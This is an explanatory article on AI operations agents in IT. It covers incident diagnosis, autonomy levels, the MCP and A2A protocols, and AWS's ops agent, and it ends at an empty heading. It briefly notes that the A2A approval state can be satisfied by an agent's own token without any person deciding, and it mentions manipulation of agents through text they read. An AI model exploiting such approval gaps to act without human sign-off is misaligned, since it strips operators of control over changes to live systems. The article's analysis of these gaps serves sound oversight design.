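# AI agents in IT operations: how agents from different vendors work together, diagnose faults and are supervised

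## What is an operations agent, and what came before it?

An operations agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It pursues a goal, such as finding out why a website has slowed down or bringing back a failed database, by choosing its own queries and actions on IT systems, step by step. It is used in IT operations, where staff keep servers, networks and applications running and, when something breaks, work out what happened and restore the service.

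Researchers differ slightly on what separates an agent from simpler software. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, call a system agentic if it maintains state across steps, selects tools or actions and executes plans of several steps, possibly with a person approving some of them. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, require at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a lasting record of the investigation or its hypotheses, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. A chatbot that summarises an alert when an engineer pastes it in meets neither definition. Agents from different vendors can work on the same fault because there are open standards for connecting an agent to tools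 (the Model Context Protocol, or MCP) and for letting one agent delegate a task to another (the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A).

Operations agents are appealing because staff have to work through many dashboards, tickets, alerts and procedures. According to Bilal and colleagues, the number of these has grown faster over the last decade than the teams that maintain them.

### How one release breaks a service

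Large online services usually consist of microservices, small programs that teams deploy separately and that call one another over a network. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a team releases a new version of a payment service. The new version keeps objects in a cache, a store in memory for quick reuse, but sets no limit on the cache's size. As memory fills, the program spends more and more time on garbage collection, which frees memory it no longer needs, and it stalls while it does so. Payment calls slow down, and the checkout service retries them, which adds traffic to the already overloaded service. Delays grow until the service misses its stated target, and some customers abandon their orders.

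Engineers know both halves of this chain well. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes the first half, nicknamed the "GC death spiral". Garbage collection (GC) takes processor time, which slows down requests. More requests then sit in memory at once, so the program has to collect garbage even more often.

Retries can make an overload worse. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, the caller sends those again a second later, and the server receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The surplus keeps growing even though customer demand hasn't changed. When several layers of software all retry, the attempts multiply. In Google's example, three layers each make up to four attempts, so one click by a user can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database underneath.

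Engineers can't watch this chain directly, so they rely on telemetry, the records a system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting such records, lists traces, metrics and logs, and notes that application code has to emit them. A metric is a number over time, such as the payment service's memory use. A log is a series of event messages, perhaps a line for every call that timed out. A trace follows one request through many services, and here it would show a checkout request spending most of its time waiting for payment. Systems often keep only a sample of their traces, some logs go missing, and clocks on different machines disagree. If nobody recorded the size of the cache, reasoning can't recover it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system must then either request another measurement or report that the evidence can't distinguish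 between the remaining explanations.

Whether the slowdown counts as an incident depends on a target the team chose beforehand. Google's *Service Level Objectives* distinguishes three terms that people often mix up. A service-level indicator is a measurement, such as latency (the time a request takes). A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement, such as "99% of calls finish in under 100 milliseconds". A service-level agreement is a contract with the customer that sets consequences, such as a rebate, for missing an objective. SLOs deliberately leave room for failure. With a 99% target, ten thousand calls in every million may run late, and engineers call this allowance the error budget. Zhao and colleagues define an incident as an interval in which the service violates such an objective or credibly threatens to.

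Whether an alarm detects a change depends on which statistic it tracks. In an example from Google, a service's typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long. The slowest requests' times changed a great deal over the day, but an alarm set on the average would have shown no change.

### Six stages of the response

Zhao and colleagues divide the handling of an incident into six stages, each with its own output. The first, *detection*, establishes that the service is behaving abnormally, since when and how badly. In the payment case, a monitor raises an alert that checkout has become slow. One fault can set off alerts all over a system, so in the next stage, *triage*, somebody has to group the checkout alert with the memory alert from the payment service, judge how serious the incident is, and route it to the team responsible.

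To *localise* is to rank the services, individual machines, recent changes or regions of code where the cause probably lies, for example "the payment service". To *diagnose* is to explain the mechanism, with the evidence for it and any remaining doubts, for example "the new release never empties its cache, and the resulting pauses cause the retries". To *mitigate* is to choose an action, or an escalation to someone else, that restores the service objective. To *learn* is to turn the verified outcome into something that helps next time, such as a new monitor or a test that would have caught the bad release.

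Work done well at one stage can still cause mistakes at the next. Retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault look more abnormal than the source, so a tool that ranks services by how abnormal their metrics are may wrongly direct everyone to the checkout service. Google warns that engineers may see a graph of rising retries as only a symptom when the retries are making the problem worse. Its chapter also says that anyone is unlikely to fully diagnose a complicated chain of causes during the outage, particularly when the components have different owners.

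Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition that an operator could have done something about, within the chain of causes investigated so far. Other events may have come before it, another component may show a larger anomaly, and an incident may have several root causes. In the payment example, the slow checkout is a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact, and the release's configuration is the root cause.

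This distinction affects the choice of mitigation. Restarting the payment service clears its memory and may reduce latency at once, but the cache is still unbounded and begins to fill again. Rolling back to the previous version removes the fault. Google recommends restarting servers caught in a garbage-collection spiral, but it tells engineers to find the source of the failure first, because a restart can shift load onto other machines or make the failure worse if the real problem is an empty cache. It also recommends checking for recent changes and considering whether to revert them.

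A correct rollback may not end the incident immediately. Google describes a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 would almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most of the servers would already be down. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover. The payment service has recovered only when its latency and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable level.

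Responders rarely improvise all of this. AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2022), part of the cloud provider's guidance to customers, defines a runbook as a documented process to achieve a specific outcome. The simplest runbooks are checklists, and some are executable scripts. A companion page, AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues*, uses "playbook" for the guide to the investigation that comes first. In the payment case, a playbook would include comparing the start of the slowdown with the deployment history, and a runbook would list the steps of the rollback. Both can become outdated, because a step that was safe last year may be dangerous after the team has rebuilt the system around it.

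### From autonomic computing to agents

People have wanted to hand this work to machines since at least 2001. In March of that year Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, gave a keynote proposing "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. In October IBM published a manifesto about a looming crisis of software complexity. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), by two IBM researchers, then described what such systems might look like. Administrators would state goals, and the systems would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves.

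The basic unit of an autonomic system pairs a *managed element*, such as a database or a printer, with an *autonomic manager*. The manager runs a loop in which it monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. Operations teams already worked much this way by hand. Google's account of how people use service level objectives (SLOs) describes nearly the same cycle: measure the service, compare the result with the target, figure out what needs to happen, and do it.

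Kephart and Chess give an example close to the payment one. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component only then reads the log files, combines them with a map of which module depends on which, infers which module is at fault, and sends a report to a human developer. The service is therefore safe before the cause is known. Kephart and Chess also expected trust to grow gradually. Automated functions would at first collect information, later advise, and eventually make and carry out lower-level decisions.

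Progress was slower than envisioned. According to *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), early autonomic systems relied on hand-written rules and predefined policies, which worked within limits but struggled as computing environments became more dynamic. The paper, which reuses the 2003 title, examines whether language models can achieve the original vision.

The research firm Gartner named the next wave "AIOps" in 2016, meaning the use of machine learning and data analysis in IT operations. Zhao and colleagues divide it into two generations. First-generation models turn telemetry into a score, a prediction or a label, for example that a stretch of memory readings is abnormal or that a disk will probably fail. Second-generation models also use the structure of the service, such as the graph of which program calls which, so they are better at tracing a symptom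 back towards its source. In most models of both generations, engineers decide in advance what data goes in, and the same steps run for every incident. A model trained on memory metrics can flag the payment service early and with little computation, but it can't check the deployment history, because engineers didn't include that in its input.

An agent's path depends on what it has just found. Given the alert about checkout, it might pull a few traces and see that the time goes into payment calls. That result makes the payment service's memory graph worth a look, and a climb that starts at a particular hour makes the list of releases worth a look. Had the traces pointed to the network instead, the second query would have been a different one. Zhao and colleagues write the choice at time t as:

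dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

The decision dₜ can be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing, and "~" means that the agent samples its decision from a probability distribution, so the same situation can lead to different steps. The policy takes into account the candidate causes still under consideration (Bₜ), everything observed so far (O₀:ₜ), the current map of dependencies (Gₜ), operational knowledge such as runbooks (Kₜ), the available tools (T), and the rules and permissions in force (P). If the decision is an action, it must belong to a set of actions that the agent may take without a new human decision. After each result, the agent updates its candidate causes and chooses again.

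Operations agents still rely on the older methods. Running a language model directly over raw logs or metrics is expensive and has produced mixed results, so Zhao and colleagues still prefer specialised models for high-frequency scoring. They see language models as useful for interpreting alerts, linking them to changes and runbooks, and choosing the next analysis.

Today's operations agents descend fairly directly from IBM's loop. Zhang and colleagues built an experimental version on Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of microservices. They gave each microservice its own agent and put a manager agent above them to split requests such as "reduce latency" into smaller tasks. Their version reduces the separate modules of the 2003 design to two: a planner that writes the steps, often as executable commands, and an executor that runs them and returns the results. If the goal is still unmet,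 the cycle repeats. Bilal and colleagues also place operations agents in the tradition of Kephart and Chess, but they list failures that come with the new tools, including wrong diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe use of tools and manipulation through the text an agent reads.

### Five levels of authority

A program that reads logs and one that rolls back releases may run on the same language model, but a mistake by the second can take a shop offline. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort systems by authority, which they define as the strongest behaviour a system performs without a new human decision.

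| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores, classifies or ranks the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | DeepLog, which flags departures from the normal order of log events |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves, summarises, explains and recommends | Select the evidence and carry out every action | RCACopilot, which explains a likely cause after a predefined routine has collected the data |
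| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries, one after another | Approve the conclusions and all changes | RCAgent, which picks diagnostic tools within an Alibaba Cloud workflow |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or executes a limited action that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise the step from plan to action | A supervised runbook executor |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and carries out reversible actions from a pre-approved set | Define the policy and review exceptions | STRATUS, a group of agents that mitigates faults in test environments and can undo its changes |

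The L3 row describes a type of system because none of the 22 language-model systems that the survey audited worked at that level.

On the night of the payment incident, an L0 detector would give the memory graph a high anomaly score. An L1 copilot would use what the engineer supplied to draft a note naming the release as the likely cause. An L2 investigator would find the release by itself, going from traces to memory to deployment history, but would take no action. At L3, the system would prepare the rollback, show the engineer what would change, and wait for approval. At L4, it would carry out the rollback without waiting if the team had approved this kind of rollback in advance. The survey recommends more safeguards at this level: a canary (a trial on a small part of the live system), a check afterwards that the service has recovered, and a switch that lets people stop the whole process.

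A system's authority to make changes is separate from its ability to diagnose faults. Google's cluster manager Borg, which *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes, checks whether tasks are healthy and restarts those that are not. It doesn't diagnose anything, yet it changes live systems without human approval. mABC is a panel of specialised agents that discuss a fault and vote on its cause. The panel follows a fixed procedure to work through evidence it has been given, and Zhao and colleagues class it as L1. Using a larger model, more fluent prose or more agents doesn't raise a system's level.

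The formula shows the same separation. New evidence can shorten the list of candidate causes, Bₜ, and make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it cannot enlarge the set of allowed actions. An L2 agent is not allowed to roll back the payment release, even if it is 99% sure that the release is the cause.

Other scales exist, but the same level number can mean different things on each. Bilal and colleagues define each level by which tools an agent may use to read, which it may use to write, and which gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and human approvals. They also distinguish permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. Zhang and colleagues reported that their Sock Shop agents reached "Level 3 autonomy", but their five levels correspond to different kinds of maintenance tasks, so the grade reflects what the agents managed to do in a test. Level 3 on Zhao and colleagues'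 scale specifies who has to approve an action before it happens.

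## How do agents from different vendors find each other and pass on work?

The payment slowdown can easily involve three companies. The service runs on one vendor's cloud, a second vendor's monitoring product stores the traces, and the team records planned changes in a third vendor's ticketing system. If each vendor supplies its own operations agent, those agents need a way to find one another, hand over work and wait for results. A2A provides this. Each agent uses MCP to reach its own tools, such as a metrics store.

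### How an agent uses a tool

Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol. An MCP *server* is a program that provides tools or data, such as a monitoring vendor's store of metrics. An MCP *client* is the part of the agent's software that connects to the server and sends it requests.

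The client can ask the server for a list of its tools. Each entry is a *tool description*: the tool's name, an explanation in plain language, and the arguments it takes. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the language model's input. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends them off as a *tool call*. A call for the payment service's memory use might look like this, with some fields left out:

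```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_metric",
            "arguments": {"service": "payment", "metric": "memory", "hours": 6}}}
```

The server runs the query and returns a *result*, here six hours of readings, which the software adds to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step, perhaps a call to another tool that lists recent releases. The model has no direct access to the database. Its only information about the tool comes from the description and the results, so a vague description can lead it to query the wrong data.

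The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In earlier versions, the client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server had to keep a record of it. Now every request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so a vendor that runs twenty copies of its server can send any request to any copy. The list of tools also no longer varies between connections, according to the version's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs continuity between calls, it returns a handle, a reference such as "query-17", which the model passes back as an argument in the next call.

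*Why MCP 2026-07-28 spec drops sessions and goes stateless* (2026) reports that authorisation in the new version's release candidate follows OAuth, a widely used web standard in which a program presents a token with limited permissions instead of somebody's password. According to *MCP 2026-07-28*, by the software company noze, the revision made the authorisation rules stricter in three places. The client identity inside each request is no substitute for a token, because the client fills it in itself. In the project's own sample, it consists of a name and a version number, "my-app" and "1.0".

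A valid token can establish that an agent is allowed to call a rollback tool, but an agent at L3 still needs a person to approve the rollback.

### How one agent finds another

A2A allows for an agent at another company to investigate for an hour, come back with a question or decline the job, whereas a tool returns the result of a call. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the application or agent that makes a request the *client* and the agent that does the work the *server*, or *remote agent*. An agent can be a server in one exchange and a client in the next, and it can use MCP to reach its own tools while working for a client.

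Ghumare (2026) writes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 of the standard was frozen on 12 March 2026. The guide reduces the standard to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact.

An agent card is a file in JSON, a text format of named values. The remote agent publishes it on its own domain at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so a client that knows the domain knows where to look. A client can also get the card from a catalogue, or an administrator can enter its address by hand. A short card for the monitoring vendor's agent, with the addresses left out, could read:

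```json
{"name": "Monitoring agent",
 "description": "Explains slow or failing services",
 "version": "3.1",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
   {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
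 "skills": [{"id": "explain-latency", "name": "Explain latency",
             "description": "Finds where the time goes in slow requests",
             "tags": ["traces", "metrics"]}]}
```

The A2A Protocol specification requires only these fields. Optional ones include the provider's name, the login methods the agent accepts, and a digital signature that lets a client check that nobody has altered the card. The card contains no passwords or tokens, so the client has to obtain those separately. An agent may also offer an extended card to clients that have logged in. For example, a monitoring vendor could show everyone that its agent explains latency, but show only paying customers that it can also change alert settings.

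The list under `supportedInterfaces` gives the ways to reach the agent, in the agent's order of preference. Each entry names an address, a protocol version and a *binding*, which is the form the messages take. A2A has three official bindings: JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP with JSON. All three must offer the same operations and return equivalent results. A client uses the first entry it supports, so a cloud agent that can't use gRPC would skip the first entry on this card and use the second.

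The client must also state its protocol version with each request. If it leaves the version out, the remote agent must assume 0.3, the last draft before 1.0. An agent that doesn't support the requested version must return an error. Version 1.0 broke compatibility with earlier versions. Cards now hold a list of addresses instead of just one, and the format of messages and events changed too. Vendors have moved to 1.0 at different speeds. The JavaScript software development kit reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the freeze, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide. MuleSoft moved from 0.3 to 1.0 in August, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes*. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation still shows a 0.3 card at the standard address. Two agents that both "support A2A" may be unable to communicate unless one of them offers both versions.

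### Messages, artifacts and tasks

A *message* is one communication between client and remote agent. It has an identifier, a role that marks which side sent it, and one or more *parts*. Each part contains exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. An *artifact* is something the agent has produced, such as a report, and also consists of parts. The A2A Protocol specification recommends artifacts for all results because messages may get lost. A client that disconnects and reconnects can miss some messages, and the remote agent decides which ones to keep in the history.

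The remote agent may answer a simple request with a single message. Otherwise it creates a *task*, a lasting record with an identifier, a current state, and any artifacts and history. Only the remote agent can issue a task's identifier. It may also assign a context identifier, which groups related tasks so that a later request can build on an earlier one.

A task is always in one of nine states. In the protocol each name starts with `TASK_STATE_`, which the table leaves out.

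| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The agent has acknowledged the task | Further updates; the client may request cancellation |
| WORKING | The agent is processing the task | Further updates; the client may request cancellation |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The agent needs more information | The client sends a message with the same task identifier, and work continues |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Work continues once the agent has it; the client may also negotiate or refuse |
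| COMPLETED | The task finished successfully | Nothing; further work needs a new task |
| FAILED | The task ended with an error | Nothing; further work needs a new task |
| CANCELED | Someone cancelled the task before it finished | Nothing; further work needs a new task |
| REJECTED | The agent has decided not to do the task | Nothing; further work needs a new task |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | No defined rule |

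The specification groups task states into classes and bases its rules on them, without listing every permitted transition. COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELED and REJECTED are *terminal*, so sending a message to a task in one of these states, or trying to cancel it, produces an error. INPUT_REQUIRED and AUTH_REQUIRED are *interrupted*, meaning the task has paused and can resume. An agent may reject a task at the outset, or later if it decides that it can't or won't continue. UNSPECIFIED exists mainly because A2A's data format needs a zero value.

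Two of the looser rules matter a good deal in operations. Cancellation is only a request, and the remote agent may be unable to carry it out, so an engineer who cancels a task halfway through a change can't assume that the change has stopped. Agents also don't have to detect repeated messages. If the cloud agent sends a request to open a ticket, the network fails before the reply arrives, and the agent sends the request again, the ticketing agent may recognise the message's identifier and ignore the copy, or it may open a second ticket.

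Clients can follow a task by *polling* (asking for its current state at intervals), by keeping a connection open to receive a *stream* of updates, or by registering an address to which the agent sends *push notifications*. Polling always works, while the other two depend on what the agent's card offers. By default, a client that sends a message waits until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. Ghumare considers that sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, because a gateway between client and agent is likely to time out first. A client can instead set the `returnImmediately` field to get the task's identifier at once and check back later.

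### One exchange across three vendors

Suppose the cloud vendor's agent has received the checkout alert and found the monitoring agent's card. It sends the monitoring agent a question over HTTP. This message and the ones after it omit some required fields, such as the role.

```json
{"message": {"messageId": "m-1",
  "parts": [{"text": "Why has the payment service been slow since 02:10?"}]}}
```

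The monitoring agent creates a task and starts work. It may use MCP to pull traces, read the memory graph and look up the deployment history, but A2A doesn't cover any of that and the cloud agent sees none of it. When the task is complete, the cloud agent receives this:

```json
{"task": {"id": "t-81", "contextId": "c-5",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "a-1", "name": "Latency report",
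    "parts": [{"data": {"service": "payment",
                        "likelyCause": "release 4.2: cache has no size limit",
                        "firstSeen": "02:10"}}]}]}}
```

COMPLETED means that the monitoring agent has reported its task as successfully finished, not that anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. The monitoring vendor chose the field name `likelyCause`, since A2A allows any structured data in an artifact. Another vendor might use `rootCause` for the same thing, or use `likelyCause` for whichever service had the most unusual metrics. The cloud agent's language model can probably handle different names for the same thing, but it has to guess what a vendor means by a given name.

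The cloud agent now turns to the ticketing agent, whose card it has also read:

```json
{"message": {"messageId": "m-2",
  "parts": [{"text": "Open a change request: roll back payment release 4.2."},
            {"data": {"service": "payment",
                      "likelyCause": "release 4.2: cache has no size limit"}}]}}
```

The cloud agent has to copy the finding into the message because task `t-81` and context `c-5` belong to the monitoring agent, and the ticketing agent can't look them up. Anything the cloud agent leaves out or summarises badly is lost to the person who later reads the ticket. Here it left out when the trouble began.

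The customer's policy requires a person's approval before an agent may open a change request for the payment service, so the ticketing agent stops:

```json
{"task": {"id": "t-307",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
    "message": {"parts": [{"text":
      "A change manager must approve this request in the ticketing system."}]}}}}
```

The specification requires the ticketing agent to explain what it needs, unless the two sides have already settled that another way. The cloud agent can then send a message to correct or withdraw the request, or contact someone who can approve it. If it is working on a task for another agent, such as the customer's own coordinating agent, it can also put that task into AUTH_REQUIRED. Each agent in a chain can pass the request up this way until it reaches someone who can decide.

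In this case the cloud agent alerts the change manager, who logs in to the ticketing system and approves. The approval goes directly to the ticketing agent and doesn't pass through the cloud agent. The A2A Protocol specification recommends this route, since a credential that travels through a chain of agents is exposed to each of them. The ticketing agent may resume as soon as it has the approval, without waiting for another message. The cloud agent polls the task and finds:

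```json
{"id": "t-307",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
 "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "a-9", "name": "Change request",
   "parts": [{"data": {"number": "CHG-1042", "status": "open"}}]}]}
```

Polling is the safe choice here because the specification is inconsistent about streams. One passage recommends that the agent keep a stream open while it waits for approval, but another has the stream close when the task reaches an interrupted state. A cloud agent that relied only on the stream could wait indefinitely without learning that the ticket had been created.

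The payment service is still slow. The manager has approved opening a change request, but the rollback needs separate permission from whoever controls the deployment system.

### How much does AUTH_REQUIRED guarantee?

AUTH_REQUIRED gives agents from different vendors a common way to pause for approval, but it doesn't guarantee that a person decides. The specification lists human approval before a destructive action as one use of the state, and getting an access token for another service as another. It also allows the client to satisfy the request itself, or to turn to "another human, agent, or service". If the ticketing agent accepts a token that the cloud agent already holds, the task can pause and resume within a second without any person being involved. To make sure a person approves the action, the ticketing vendor has to require a decision from a human account that no agent can use.

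AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the standard also explicitly leaves undefined what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. Suppose the ticketing agent keeps the credential it received for CHG-1042. The protocol sets no expiry date to prevent the agent from using that credential for another change next week. AGNTCY wants permissions that apply to one task, together with an agent identity that others can verify cryptographically. The project has an interest in this solution because it proposes adding its own identity system, but the standard lacks these definitions regardless of which product is used to supply them.

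Ghumare, who read the specification in August 2026, reports two rules that narrow the gap. An agent must not treat the AUTH_REQUIRED state as permission for anything, and it must not assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task. At least one published copy of the specification has neither rule, so developers who used that copy may have built agents that don't follow them.

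Implementations can lose the state. Corti, a healthcare AI company, documents that its agents show AUTH_REQUIRED and REJECTED only over JSON-RPC. Over plain HTTP, both appear as FAILED with an explanatory message, although the specification requires the bindings to behave alike. If the ticketing vendor did the same, a task waiting for approval would appear to the cloud agent as failed. The agent might reasonably open a new task, and the change manager would then have two requests for the same rollback.

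### What an opaque agent hides

A2A treats the remote agent as *opaque*. According to Ghumare, the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. In the exchange above, the cloud agent can't see which databases the monitoring agent queried, which language model it runs on, what it remembers about this customer's earlier incidents, or which explanations it considered and dropped.

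Vendors have good reasons to keep their agents' internal workings private. The way an agent investigates is a large part of what a monitoring company sells, and the companies behind A2A include direct competitors. Keeping these details private also makes upgrades easier, because the monitoring vendor can replace its language model or rebuild its database without disrupting customers' agents, as long as the card and the messages stay the same. The vendor can also keep the credentials for its internal systems inside those systems. A customer who wants to combine products from several companies could probably never get them to accept an arrangement that required each to disclose its methods.

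The drawback is that the client has little to check a diagnosis against. Zhao and colleagues expect a diagnosis to come with its evidence and remaining doubts. A2A artifacts can carry this information, but the protocol only requires them to have an identifier and at least one part. If the monitoring product kept one trace in a hundred and the important ones are missing, the cloud agent will find out only if the monitoring vendor chose to report it. A customer can require by contract that artifacts include the queries and readings behind the diagnosis.

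The card has no standard field for an agent's authority level or its blast radius, meaning the systems and data that one wrong action could damage. A skill called "Fix latency" might produce a recommendation or restart servers. Vendors can define extensions to the protocol and list them on the card. If they mark an extension as compulsory, clients that don't support it get an error. Vendors could use an extension to specify an agent's authority level if they first agreed on a scale.

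### What the standard leaves out

A2A has no common registry. A client can use the fixed path only if it already knows which domain it wants, so an agent that needs help diagnosing a database can't use it to find out who offers that. The specification mentions curated catalogues but doesn't define one, and Ghumare concludes that an organisation with many agents has to build or buy its own index. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists consolidating registry efforts on the project's roadmap. The missing registry may be a minor problem for operations teams, since most would want to approve each outside agent by hand before it sees their telemetry.

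Skills have no shared meaning either. A skill consists of an identifier, a name, a description, some tags and optional examples, and each vendor writes these freely. One monitoring company may use "root cause analysis" for the full chain from release to retries, and another for a ranking of suspicious services. To choose between agents, the client needs either a language model that compares the descriptions or a manually written table of which agent gets which kind of job. A language model will tend to favour the vendor that describes its agent best. Ghumare advises developers who publish agents to treat the examples on a card almost as advertising copy.

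The third gap concerns tenants, the separate customers or departments that share one installation. An entry in the list of interfaces may include a `tenant` value, which the client has to repeat in every request so that the server can route it. The protocol doesn't define the value's format or meaning. One vendor might use it for a customer, another for a region, and another for an agent behind a shared address. Since the value is only used for routing, it doesn't prove that the caller belongs to a given customer. The server has to authenticate every request and limit the results to what the caller may see, according to rules that each vendor sets.

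### From Google to a shared foundation

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. IBM's rival standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025, and version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation already looked after MCP. Its *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that competitors will rely on a shared protocol only if none of them controls it.

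### Is A2A an unnecessary layer?

The cloud agent may not need A2A. Ticketing systems have long had ordinary programming interfaces, and a few lines of code can open a change request through one. The monitoring vendor could also present its agent as a single MCP tool called "investigate" that takes a question and returns a report. Engineers also have to secure, update and debug every protocol they add. *A2A agent cards*, a guide for website builders from specification.website, rates A2A as optional for now, useful for a product that is an agent or wraps one but overkill for a static brochure site.

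Recent changes to MCP strengthen this objection. Two of the clearest reasons for a separate agent protocol were slow work and questions that come up mid-task. The release candidate for MCP's July version included an extension for long-running tasks, and noze describes a new mechanism in that version for when the server needs something from the client.

The usual argument for A2A is that it reduces custom integration work. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, companies that deployed agents from different frameworks had to write new integration code for every pairing. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, whereas with a common standard each agent needs only one implementation. Any shared standard would save this work, so this is a good argument against custom interfaces, but it doesn't show that A2A is better than MCP.

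The stronger argument for A2A is that it standardizes how agents report what happens to a task between request and result. Any client that follows the standard can distinguish between a task that was refused, one that failed and one that is waiting for approval, and it can pass the approval request upwards. If each vendor wrapped its agent as an MCP tool, the vendors would still have to agree on how to express these states. MCP is enough for reading the payment service's memory graph, and an ordinary interface is simpler than either protocol for opening a ticket in a known format. A2A makes more sense when the other agent runs its own investigation, may take an hour, and may refuse or need someone's permission along the way.

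Companies are adopting A2A, though most of the evidence concerns what vendors support rather than what customers do. Microsoft (2026) has built A2A into its agent framework, so developers can call outside agents and offer their own to others. The foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations and reports production use in mobile platforms, cloud infrastructure, finance, supply chains and enterprise IT. Its most concrete example is on phones, where Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its built-in assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants the same way. In its announcement, the foundation did not report how many tasks were completed or how often they failed, and it did not name any company that uses A2A to handle IT incidents with agents from several vendors.

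## Which products join agents across vendors, and what do they let them do?

AWS Ops Agent, a commercial operations agent from the cloud provider, can take part in an exchange like the one over the payment service. It can read monitoring data held by other companies, accept requests from outside agents, and pass questions on to them. AWS released it in preview as AWS DevOps Agent on 2 December 2025 and made it generally available on 31 March 2026, according to AWS re:Post's *Accelerate incident resolution with AWS DevOps Agent*. A year after the preview, AWS presented Ops Agent as the successor to DevOps Agent at its annual conference, re:Invent, as MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reports. Most published accounts of its use therefore call it DevOps Agent.

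### Reading other vendors' data

A customer starts by creating an Agent Space, a container that determines which cloud accounts and outside products the agent can reach. AWS lists built-in connections to monitoring products from Datadog, Dynatrace, New Relic, Splunk and Grafana, to the code repositories GitHub and GitLab, and to ServiceNow and PagerDuty, which handle tickets and alert engineers. Customers can connect other products through their own MCP servers. The agent uses these sources to map the customer's services and their dependencies.

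Inside the customer's AWS account, the agent works under a role, which is a named set of permissions. According to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, the role needs at least permission to read metrics, alarms, logs, lists of servers and databases, the history of configuration changes, and CloudTrail, which logs who did what in the account. In the payment case, the traces could come from a connection to New Relic or Datadog.

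An alarm, a ticket, an engineer's question or another agent can start an investigation. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how an alarm starts one. When an application loses its connection, for example, an alarm sends a notification that starts a short program. The program signs the alarm with a secret key and sends the signed alarm to the agent's webhook, a web address that accepts events. The signature lets the agent check that the alarm came from someone who holds the key. The agent then reads the firewall's logs and rules, the records of network traffic, the routing tables and recent configuration changes, and presents a likely cause and a mitigation plan for someone to review.

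AWS demonstrated this with three faults: a domain on a deny list, firewall rules in the wrong priority order, and traffic that took different routes out and back. The agent found the cause each time. AWS chose the cases itself, so they show how the chain works but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

A separate triage agent judges how serious each incident is and links duplicate tickets to the main investigation, so the duplicates don't start investigations of their own. This saves work, but if the agent mistakes a second fault for a duplicate, nobody investigates that fault until an engineer notices.

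### From read-only to approved changes

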